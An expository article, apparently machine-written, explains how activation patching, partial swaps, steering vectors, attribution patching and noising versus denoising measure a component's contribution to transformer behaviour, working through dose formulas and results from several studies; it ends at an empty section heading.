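# Graded steering and full activation swaps as measures of a component's contribution to model behaviour

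## What activation swaps and steering vectors do to a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate numbers called activations. To find out how much one part of the network contributes to a behaviour, researchers change that part's activation while the network runs and record how the output changes. Two procedures are common. In an activation swap, the researcher replaces the activation with the value that the same part takes on another, closely matched prompt. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value. A swap gives one number for each part, while steering at many strengths gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the output changes with the coefficient. It is an open question whether either procedure measures how much a part contributes and, if so, which is the better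 guide.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added.

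Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a prompt can take information from the stream at an earlier word and add it to the stream at the last one. Later positions cannot affect earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons multiplies a fixed vector by a single number (the neuron's activation on the current input) and adds the result to the stream. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning parts whose output a researcher can change on its own. A direction in activation space also counts as a component, because a researcher can push an activation either way along it without changing the rest of the vector.

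After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters need a single number, called a readout, to represent the behaviour. One widely used readout is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome".

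In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than other readouts because the residual stream is a sum and, apart from a normalisation step, the logit difference is a linear function of that sum. A component can therefore add one unit to the logit difference whatever the other components are doing. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference also rises when an intervention merely damages the model and the wrong answer loses its lead, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

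### One swap, step by step

A full activation swap is usually called activation patching in the literature, and is also known as "interchange intervention". The researcher starts with a contrast pair, two prompts that differ only in the property under study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". By convention, one prompt is called "clean" and the other "corrupted", though neither contains an error. The researcher then runs the model three times.

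1. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the researcher stores the activations of the components of interest, say the output of every attention head.
2. On the Colosseum prompt, the researcher leaves everything alone and records the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. On the Colosseum prompt again, the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. All later layers compute with the foreign value in place, and the researcher reads the two logits once more.

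If "Paris" gains on "Rome" in the third run, the component carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. To put a size on the gain, Zhang and Nanda divide it by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose the clean run gives +4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run −2. The effect is then 2/8, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing and 1 that it restored the clean answer in full. Repeating the third run for one component after another produces a map of the network with a score in every cell.

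Patching requires the token positions of the two prompts to line up, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes from patching every pair whose two versions differ in token count.

The choice of partner prompt matters more, because a component that responds the same way to both prompts will score zero, however much the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a sentence about the Colosseum. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language of the text, while swapping in activations from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. Using one prompt that asks for the city and another that asks for the country shows where it chooses the attribute.

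In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how much activation swaps affect language models' judgements of whether short factual statements are true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted, and kept the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. They then measured the logit margin for the right verdict, summed over the two statements in a pair. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this margin averaged 7.78 over 532 pairs. Giving a single neuron in layer 18 the value it takes on the partner statement reduced the margin to 3.67, a loss of 52.7 per cent. In three models from other families, swapping two neurons together removed between 54 and 57 per cent of the margin.

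The effect of a swap can depend on the activations in the rest of the model at the time (an interaction), and scores for different components need not add up to 100. The 52.7 per cent therefore can't be read as the neuron's share of a total, with the other 47.3 per cent left for everything else.

### Noising and denoising

A swap can run in two directions. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activation. The true/false experiment was an example of noising, because the model's original verdict was correct and the partner's value weakened it. Ablation, which overwrites the activation with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated prompt, resembles noising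 without the matched partner.

The effects of noising and denoising a component often differ in more than sign. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why using three imaginary components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. If C is active only when both A and B are, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C is active when at least one of A and B is, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one does no harm because the other still activates C. In real transformers, heads that depend on earlier heads approximate the first arrangement, and backup heads approximate the second.

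Their other toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects the completion. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies the neuron but misses the head, because the neuron's stored activation from the clean prompt already includes the head's contribution. A late component can therefore get a perfect denoising score even when an earlier component is indispensable. Since the number a swap returns depends on the swap's direction, a researcher who quotes it has to say which direction was used.

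### One steering vector, step by step

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations as it processed unrelated text. They call this method activation addition. The difference between two words includes much besides the intended contrast, so Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

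The averaged recipe begins with a behaviour and a set of N prompts, each with one reply that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The model processes every prompt together with each of its replies, and the researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. Write a⁺ for the activation with the reply that shows the behaviour and a⁻ for the other. The steering vector is the average difference:

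v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

The model then runs once for each token it writes, and during these runs the researcher replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer with h + αv. Rimsky and colleagues do this at every position after the user's prompt. The steering coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. Positive values push the model towards the behaviour and negative values push it away (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

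In this method, the component under study is a direction in the residual stream, and the researcher doesn't need to know which heads or neurons contribute to it. Steering can also target smaller parts of the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an older method, Inference-Time Intervention, that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along a direction separating true from false examples.

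*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses half of a set of 100 items to build a steering vector and the other half to test it. Some of the items fall into a "derail" class of responses. The vector v is the average activation on the derail items minus the average on the others, rescaled to length one. During generation, the experiment adds αv at every token at layer 40, halfway through the network. The model always picks its most probable next token, so chance doesn't affect the comparison, and a run at α = 0 serves as the control. A judging procedure then assigns the finished text to a class. This measure is coarser than a logit difference, but it captures the behaviour that people care about.

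Rescaling v changes what the coefficient α means. If v has length one, α = 5 adds a vector of length 5. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps the raw difference, so α = 5 adds five times the average difference in activations between the two sets of prompts. Coefficients from different experiments therefore can't be compared without knowing the length of v in each. The paper also uses random vectors of matching length as a control, since any sufficiently large added vector may change the output.

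Contrast sets cause the same problem for steering vectors as for swaps. The two sets often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the target concept, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may then encode these incidental differences. Averaging does not remove a difference that is present in every pair. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier findings that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual prompts, and that high steering strengths can reduce text quality. In Braun's own tests, steering was more reliable when the differences a⁺ − a⁻ pointed in similar directions across pairs.

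### One number or a curve

An activation swap replaces the component's current value with the value it takes on the partner prompt, so the size and direction of the change vary from pair to pair. Steering keeps the current value and adds the same vector αv to it on every prompt. Because steering has no natural endpoint like the partner's value, the researcher has to choose a range for α.

Graded steering shows how a component's effect changes with the size of the intervention, which a full swap cannot show because it measures only one point. Suppose full swaps of two components both score 0.5. Moving the first component halfway to its partner's value scores 0.25, while moving the second halfway scores 0. The first responds in proportion and the second has a threshold, but the full swap gives both the same score. Ahmad and colleagues make this argument against deletion experiments, since deleting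 a component and watching the others adjust cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from one that was responding in proportion all along.

The swap's number, however, is defined by a stated pair of prompts and a value that the model itself produced on one of them. The steering curve depends on every choice made in constructing v, and a large enough α produces activations that no ordinary prompt would. A steep curve shows that the output responds to steering the component, but the model may not rely on that component when it isn't steered.

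The idea of combining the two procedures is nearly as old as activation addition. In 2023 a reader who studied gridworld agents (small models that walk around a grid of squares) described an "injection coefficient scan" in a comment on the first forum post about the method. The commenter ran the same input 128 times with coefficients from −10 to 10, split the residual stream into the parts that each component had added, and plotted each component's contribution to the decision against the coefficient. The commenter added the vector at one place, so the plots showed how each component responded to a change made elsewhere in the model. The comment also proposed trying a continuous coefficient in activation patching, which would allow partial swaps. It reported promising results but gave no data.

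A later study, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, reports related curves for a gridworld agent. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start of a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The study varied the strength of the direction that encodes "key" or "ball" and plotted the logit difference between turning left and turning right. The curve was close to S-shaped in some scenarios and may have been a straight line in others. The study cautiously suggests that different shapes could point to different mechanisms inside the same small model.

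## Putting swaps, ablations and steering on one dose scale

A full swap moves a component from its activation on one prompt to its activation on the partner prompt. The distance between those two values can serve as the unit for any other change to the component. If the activation is a on the prompt being processed and a′ on the partner, setting it to a value v gives a dose of

s = (v − a) / (a′ − a)

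The researcher sets the component's activation to v = a + s(a′ − a), where a is its original value, a′ is the partner's value and s is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, 0.5 moves it halfway to the partner's value, and 1 is a full swap. Doses above 1 overshoot the partner's value, and negative doses move the activation away from it.

Ahmad and colleagues express the same doses on a signed scale, λ = 1 − 2s, where λ = 1 is the unmodified model and λ = −1 is a full swap. They set the midpoint at λ = 0 because a component held there has the same activation on both prompts and no longer distinguishes them. In their experiments on true and false statements, they used eight doses: five from s = 0 to s = 1, then s = 2, 3 and 4.

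### Ablations as doses

The formula works for any v, including the values used in ablations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, and averages 2.4 over a dataset. On the true statement, a swap sets the neuron to 3, which gives s = 1. Setting it to the dataset average gives (2.4 − 1)/(3 − 1), or s = 0.7. Setting it to zero gives (0 − 1)/(3 − 1), or s = −0.5. Here zero ablation moves the neuron further from the false statement's value, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it as intended.

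For another pair, the same neuron may have activations of 1.9 and 2.1. Setting it to zero is the same ablation as before, but it is now at s = −9.5, because the two values are so close together that any replacement far from both counts as a very large dose.

This is what Ahmad and colleagues mean when they say that every ablation is a dose. The researcher picks the replacement value, but the dose also depends on a and a′, which differ from pair to pair. They present this as a change of variable, so the formula itself needs no experiment to support it. Their measurements show how far the doses stray in practice:

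- Zero ablation is neutral (λ = 0) only if the midpoint of the pair happens to be zero, which is rare for neurons that specialise in the task.
- Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset contains as many true statements as false ones. On individual pairs, however, λ reached a magnitude of 5.1, which corresponds to s of about −2 or 3.
- Resample ablation takes the value from a randomly drawn prompt. If the draw comes from a balanced set of true and false statements, the dose is close to a coin toss between 0 and 1. A coin toss between exactly those two doses would give λ a variance of 1, and the measured variances ran from 1.35 to 2.48. If the draw comes from ordinary text on which the neuron averages about zero, the result is zero ablation with noise added.

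The paper uses this to reinterpret self-repair, the apparent compensation by other components after an ablation.

An older comparison on a different task also found that an ablation's effect depends heavily on the replacement value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablated attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, a small early language model. Each prompt introduces two people, say Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person who receives an apple from Mary, so the model should continue with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement value that disturbed the model's predictions least. For the median component, this constant disturbed predictions 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation.

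All four replacements delete whatever the component conveyed about the prompt, so deletion can't explain the differences between them. Li and Janson attribute the excess to "spoofing", meaning that the new value carries misleading information into later layers. A zero at s = −9.5 would be a clear case. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. One replacement, like a swap, took its value from a matched prompt with other names. Its ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.590 with zero ablation's ranking and 0.907 with the best constant's.

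The dose is exact only when the activation is a single number, such as a neuron's activation or the coordinate along one direction. An attention head outputs a vector, and neither the zero vector nor the average vector has to lie on the line between the head's outputs on the two prompts. If they don't, ablating the head also moves its output off that line, and s describes only part of the change. In the linear model that Ahmad and colleagues use, one change to a neuron can also amount to different doses for different later components when the task has more than two possible answers.

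### Four operations that researchers call graded

A partial swap is only one way to vary the strength of an intervention. Writing h for the current activation and h′ for its value on the partner prompt, the main options are:

1. Interpolation towards the partner replaces h with h + s(h′ − h).
2. Addition of an average direction replaces h with h + αv, as in steering.
3. Multiplication replaces h with ch, where c is a single number. At c = 1 nothing changes, and c = 0 is zero ablation.
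4. Partial projection removal replaces h with h − f(h·u)u. Here u is a direction of length one, h·u measures how far h extends along it, and f is the fraction to remove. Everything at right angles to u stays as it was.

For a single neuron, removing a fraction f of the projection is the same as multiplying the activation by 1 − f. For a vector, the two differ because multiplication scales the whole activation, while projection removal scales only the part along u.

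The table shows the results of applying these operations and the two constant ablations to the pair with activations 1 and 3. Each cell gives the new activation and the dose, which is always measured towards the other prompt's value.

| Operation | On the prompt with activation 1 | On the prompt with activation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full swap | 3 (s = 1) | 1 (s = 1) |
| Replace with the average, 2.4 | 2.4 (s = 0.7) | 2.4 (s = 0.3) |
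| Replace with zero | 0 (s = −0.5) | 0 (s = 1.5) |
| Add 2 | 3 (s = 1) | 5 (s = −1) |
| Double | 2 (s = 0.5) | 6 (s = −1.5) |
| Remove half the projection | 0.5 (s = −0.25) | 1.5 (s = 0.75) |

Only the swap gives both prompts the same dose. It also reverses the difference between them, so that the neuron is now higher on the true statement, whereas a constant replacement erases the difference. Ahmad and colleagues group fixed-strength steering with constant replacements, because neither depends on which prompt the model is processing, and argue that neither can reverse the difference. They are right about that, but they also claim that later components then receive the same input from the neuron on every prompt. This does not hold for steering, because adding 2 to both activations still leaves them 2 apart.

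The dose produced by multiplying an activation by c depends on how large the activation already is. Doubling the neuron's activation in the close pair, from 1.9 to 3.8, is a dose of 9.5, equal in size and opposite in sign to the dose from setting it to zero. Converting a curve of behaviour against c into a curve against s therefore requires the activations of each pair.

### When steering at α = 1 equals a swap

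A steering vector v is usually the average difference between paired activations. Steering with α = 1 equals a full swap only if v keeps its raw length, the researcher adds it at the layer and position where the swap would take place, and v equals the difference between the two activations in the pair. All three conditions hold if the researcher builds v from a single pair and adds it back to the member that lacks the behaviour.

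Steering by the average difference over many pairs matches a full swap only on average. If a neuron's activation differs by 1, 2 and 3 in three pairs, the average difference is 2, and adding 2 gives doses of 2, 1 and 0.67. Steering overshoots the swapped value in the first pair and falls short of it in the third, even though α is 1 for all three.

Averaging also removes whatever is particular to each pair. If we call that part e, the difference within one pair is v + e. A swap adds this whole difference, while steering adds only v. For example, suppose a pair consists of a statement that Paris is the capital of France and a false version that names Rome. The average direction may hold what false statements have in common, but the swap also brings in whatever separates Rome from Paris. If the swap changes the output and steering doesn't, the effect may have come from e, and the behaviour may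 not depend on the shared direction at all.

The number of positions matters too. A swap often overwrites one position, whereas Rimsky and colleagues steer at many, so even a perfectly matched v would change more of the computation than the swap.

### Activation scaling

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) directly compared multiplicative and additive steering. The multiplicative method replaced each activation h with h(1 + βw), where w is a number learned separately for each layer and token position, and β is a shared coefficient that sets the strength of the whole intervention. At β = 0 the model runs normally, and changing the sign of β reverses the effect. The additive method instead added βv, where v is a vector learned for each layer and token position. Both methods learned these values by gradient descent rather than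 by averaging differences over contrast pairs.

Training rewarded making the right answer lead at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1, keeping the probabilities of all other tokens about the same, and keeping as many of the learned numbers as possible near zero. One task used prompts that claim that Paris is the capital of Germany and then ask for Germany's capital. The other was a version of the name-completion task that Li and Janson used. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

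To compare scaling with the additive method, Stoehr and colleagues trained each with many settings and kept those that no other setting beat on both of two criteria. When the criteria were flipping the answer and sparing other tokens, each method produced about half of the remaining settings. When the second criterion was instead changing few numbers, scaling produced about 85 per cent. For a 19-token prompt in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, scaling also starts with only 912 numbers to learn, compared with 1,459,200 for the additive method, whose vectors each have 1,600 entries.

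Scaling carried over less well to new prompts than the vectors did. On a score where 0 means that the answer always flips as intended, scaling got −1.57 on unseen country prompts and the vectors got −0.12. Both did badly with a differently worded template, where scaling got −2.66 and the vectors −2.16. Changing only the strength of existing activations was enough to flip answers on simple tasks, but it was less effective than the vectors.

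The learned vectors offer some support for thinking in terms of strength. Stoehr and colleagues fitted them five times on the same prompt and got different directions each time, but the changes in the length of the activations were more consistent. A researcher who interprets the direction of one fitted vector may therefore be interpreting a chance result of training.

They also connected scaling to swaps by using the scores from activation patching as the values of w, which left only β to tune. This steered the model successfully on the prompt they show and on a second prompt about another country. The scores from full swaps therefore set the relative strengths for a graded intervention, but not its overall strength, because patching scores have no fixed scale on which β = 1 should flip the answer. The demonstration covers very few prompts, so it shows that the conversion can work but not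 how often it does.

### Units for the steering coefficient

To compare raw steering coefficients, a researcher needs to know the lengths of both the steering vector and the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers normally read the stream only after normalisation rescales it to a standard size, so an added vector of length 10 is a large change to a stream of length 20 but a slight one to a stream of length 500.

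The size of the residual stream varies between layers and between models. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the stream's norm grows with depth in Gemma 2 2B, and gives this as the reason the same coefficient has different effects at different layers. Ahmad and colleagues measured the typical size of an entry in the stream just before the unembedding step and found about 1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29 in Gemma-2-9b-it.

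Published coefficients vary accordingly. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers along directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into separate features. The same protocol needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to different conventions for the length of the feature vectors, and warns against concluding that Gemma's features carry more information. But its formula already divides each feature vector by its length, so the longer residual-stream vectors in Gemma models are a likelier cause.

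A common remedy is to give the steering vector length one and state the strength as a fraction of the stream's length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this to compare models of different sizes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, express strength as a fraction of the length of a typical activation at the chosen layer of GPT-4o, measured on a standard set of instructions. They first tried 1,000 feature directions at a strength of 0.4, which means that the added vector was 40 per cent as long as a typical activation. They then tested the 40 directions with the strongest effect on the behaviour at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and kept the highest strength that held incoherence to 10 per cent or less.

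The reference length can also be the length of each token's own activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this version and sweeps the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The choice matters more when activation lengths vary more within a layer. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), they vary relatively little at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, so the two versions should nearly agree there. They vary much more at most layers of Gemma models, where a fixed amount per layer would be large relative to some tokens' activations and small relative to others'.

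Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports two numbers. Within a layer, the study rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length m, so that a given α adds the same length for each behaviour. It then divides by r, the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer:

η = |α| m / r

The coefficient α specifies the intervention, and η allows comparison across layers and models.

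Equal fractions of the stream's length need not have equal effects, though. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the force behind a given coefficient rises with the stream's length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times the force at layer 24, and the paper attributes a collapse in the output's coherence to this. If only the fraction mattered, the two layers should have responded alike. Layer 24 is close to the output, so the number of layers left to process the change may also matter.

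Some graded methods have no equivalent of α. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes baselines that interpolate between the original activation and a transformed version of it, and one that rotates the activation within a plane. The interpolation baselines use a weight and the rotation baseline uses an angle, and the paper doesn't match either setting to a steering strength.

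These fractions measure the added vector against the stream, whereas s measures a change against the contrast within a pair, so none of them is a dose in the sense of s. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the average difference between paired activations has length 10. A strength of 0.4 then adds a vector of length 40, which is less than half the length of a typical activation but four times the average contrast. To get the dose for a given pair, divide the length of the added vector by the distance between the paired activations along its direction. If the vector keeps its raw length, α is already a multiple of the average contrast, but if it is rescaled to length one, readers can recover that multiple only when the paper also reports the original length.

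## What "contribution" means when it is measured by intervention

If each change to a component is assigned a dose s, the model's readout can be written as a function f(s), where f(0) is the readout of the unmodified model and f(1) is the readout after a full swap. Researchers usually use "contribution" to mean a number computed from this function, but they don't all compute the same number.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the change in the readout when the component receives its value from the partner prompt, averaged over many pairs, with the sign then dropped. The order of the last two steps matters. If a swap raises the readout by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the rest, averaging first gives a contribution of 0, while dropping the sign first gives 2. The definition averages first, but the paper's fast estimate drops the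 sign first so that opposite effects can't cancel out and hide a component.

### Endpoint, starting slope and average slope

Three numbers summarise the stretch of the curve between no intervention and a full swap:

- The endpoint, f(1) − f(0), is the result of the swap.
- The starting slope, f′(0), is the rate at which the readout changes as the dose leaves zero. Attribution patching uses it as a cheap estimate of the endpoint.
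- The average slope is the mean of f′(s) over all doses from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, a method that sums slopes along a path, estimates it.

The fundamental theorem of calculus connects them:

f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(s) ds

The doses span an interval of length 1, so the integral on the right is also the average slope. For a single component, integrated gradients and a swap measure the same quantity, and they differ only because integrated gradients approximates the integral from the slope at a limited number of doses. The starting slope equals the average slope if f is a straight line, or if the slope's departures from its starting value average to zero.

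The appeal of the starting slope is its cost. Every swap needs a run of the model to itself, and by Kramár and colleagues' count a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using gradients instead. A gradient lists how fast the readout would change with each number in an activation, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all components together. If g is the gradient at the unmodified activation a, and a′ is the partner's activation, the estimate is

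f′(0) = g · (a′ − a)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough for the whole network. Nanda estimates that this cuts the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when measuring every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

When the readout follows an S-shaped curve, the slope at a single dose can misestimate the effect of a full swap. For example, if the readout at dose s is f(s) = σ(12(s − 0.5)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it climbs from 0.0025 at s = 0 to 0.9975 at s = 1, so the swap's effect is about 0.995. The slope at any dose is 12f(1 − f), which is 0.03 at s = 0. Attribution patching uses that slope, so it would understate the effect more than thirtyfold. At s = 0.5 the slope is 3, so a gradient taken there would overstate the effect threefold. Averaging the slopes at only five doses (0,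 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) gives 0.98.

Curves like this occur inside attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax reduces to σ if only one key changes. A head that already gives a position nearly all of its attention, or nearly none, is on a flat part of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero even if a swap would redirect the attention completely. In Pythia-12B, they found many queries and keys with large swap effects but low attribution scores. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, removed most of these misses in the example they plot.

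The result can also depend on which prompt supplies the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving x from 0 to 2 therefore changes the output by 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0 and predicts no change, while the gradient at x = 0 is 1 and predicts a change of 2 over the same distance.

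With some readouts, the starting slope can't measure a component's contribution. A common one is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified model. It is zero at s = 0 and never negative, so the curve is at its minimum there and its slope is zero for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoided it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

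### How well the starting slope predicts a swap

Nanda compared gradient-based estimates with full activation swaps on GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Gradient-based estimates are reliable only for small changes, and overwriting the entire residual stream is a large change.

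Syed and colleagues scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. Attribution scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the swap scores (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should be. For the most extreme connection, Syed and colleagues plotted the readout while interpolating between the clean and corrupted activations. The curve rose steeply and then flattened, so extrapolating from its starting slope overshot the endpoint. Selecting connections by attribution score still recovered the known circuits about as well as a much slower method built on actual swaps, so a score can estimate a component's effect poorly and yet be good enough to pick out the components that matter.

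The error varies widely with the model and task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution scores with swaps in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest swap effects, they divided the average error by the range of the true effects. The result was 7.4 per cent when Gemma-2-2B completed a range of years with a later year, and 68.7 per cent when Pythia-410M recalled facts.

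They also break the error down. Written in terms of the dose, their expansion is

f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + ½f″(0) + remainder

where f″(0) measures how sharply the curve bends as it leaves zero. Their reliability score divides the size of the bending term by the size of the starting slope, and they suggest checking any component that scores above 0.3. For the S-shaped curve above, the score is about 6, so the check would catch the problem. Adding the bending term only raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21, however, because a single term can't follow the curve up and over.

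Real networks show the same limit. For name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, one correction step cut the error from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent, and five smaller steps brought it to 3.5. In Pythia-410M on the same task, a single step raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent. On factual recall, five steps removed a little over a fifth of the error in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but less than a tenth in the other three models. Integrated gradients with ten steps left errors between 32 and 64 per cent in the three models small enough to test. An exact average slope would leave no error, so either ten samples were too few for these curves or the slopes and the swaps differed in some other way.

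Most of the curvature in a dose-response curve comes from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network's response with that of the component's own activation function and found almost no correlation (r = 0.04). The curve therefore depends on both the component and everything that reads from it, so a threshold in the curve may come from later layers rather than from the component.

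*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task, so a few real swaps can correct the remaining estimates. This correction assumes that the estimates carry some information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and written instructions, and in one of them attribution and swap scores showed no significant correlation (r = 0.089). For instructions with a changed direction, attribution predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the swaps had a negative effect.

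### Noising and denoising differ by an interaction

Even with a perfect estimate of a swap's effect, researchers would still have to choose which swap to estimate. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the results of noising and denoising using components wired like AND and OR gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this difference, taken from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable.

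Let Y be the readout, a the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. M is the component, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the readout when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value in place. The two procedures then measure

noising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both give the component the same two values. They differ in what the rest of the model is processing at the time, which is the clean prompt in noising and the corrupted prompt in denoising. In a transformer there is always such a rest, since the residual stream carries information from earlier layers past every component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the noising quantity the natural indirect effect (NIE), and show that

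NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is the interaction, the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect and defined it with the rest of the system in its baseline state, so it corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. An "indirect effect" reported without a formula could be the effect measured with the rest of the model on either prompt.

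They measured both quantities for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts. In the clean prompts, one name occurs twice and the model should answer with the other. The corrupted prompts contain three different names. Earlier work had assigned roles to 26 of the heads. The table gives results for five of these in logit-difference units, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

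| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the answer name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the answer name to the output | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Turns the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Pushes against the answer name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

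L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, because restoring it in a corrupted run is more or less enough to write the right name to the output. Corrupting it in a clean run has little effect, which fits the usual account that other heads compensate for the loss. L8H6, by contrast, ranks first of 144 heads by noising but 133rd by denoising, because a signal about which name to avoid has no effect unless the copying heads have the right names to choose from. More prompts would not bring the two rankings together, because the averages are already precise and noising and denoising measure different quantities.

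Neither column is a truer measure of the heads' contribution. Denoising gives a "pure" effect in the sense that only paths through the component carry clean information. But it holds the rest of the model in its corrupted state, which is no more neutral than the clean state. Ranking by the pure effect would exclude most of the heads that detect the repeated name from the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend against trying to remove the interaction. They treat it as a result in its own right, whose sign gives a clue to the head's role.

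### When the interaction is large

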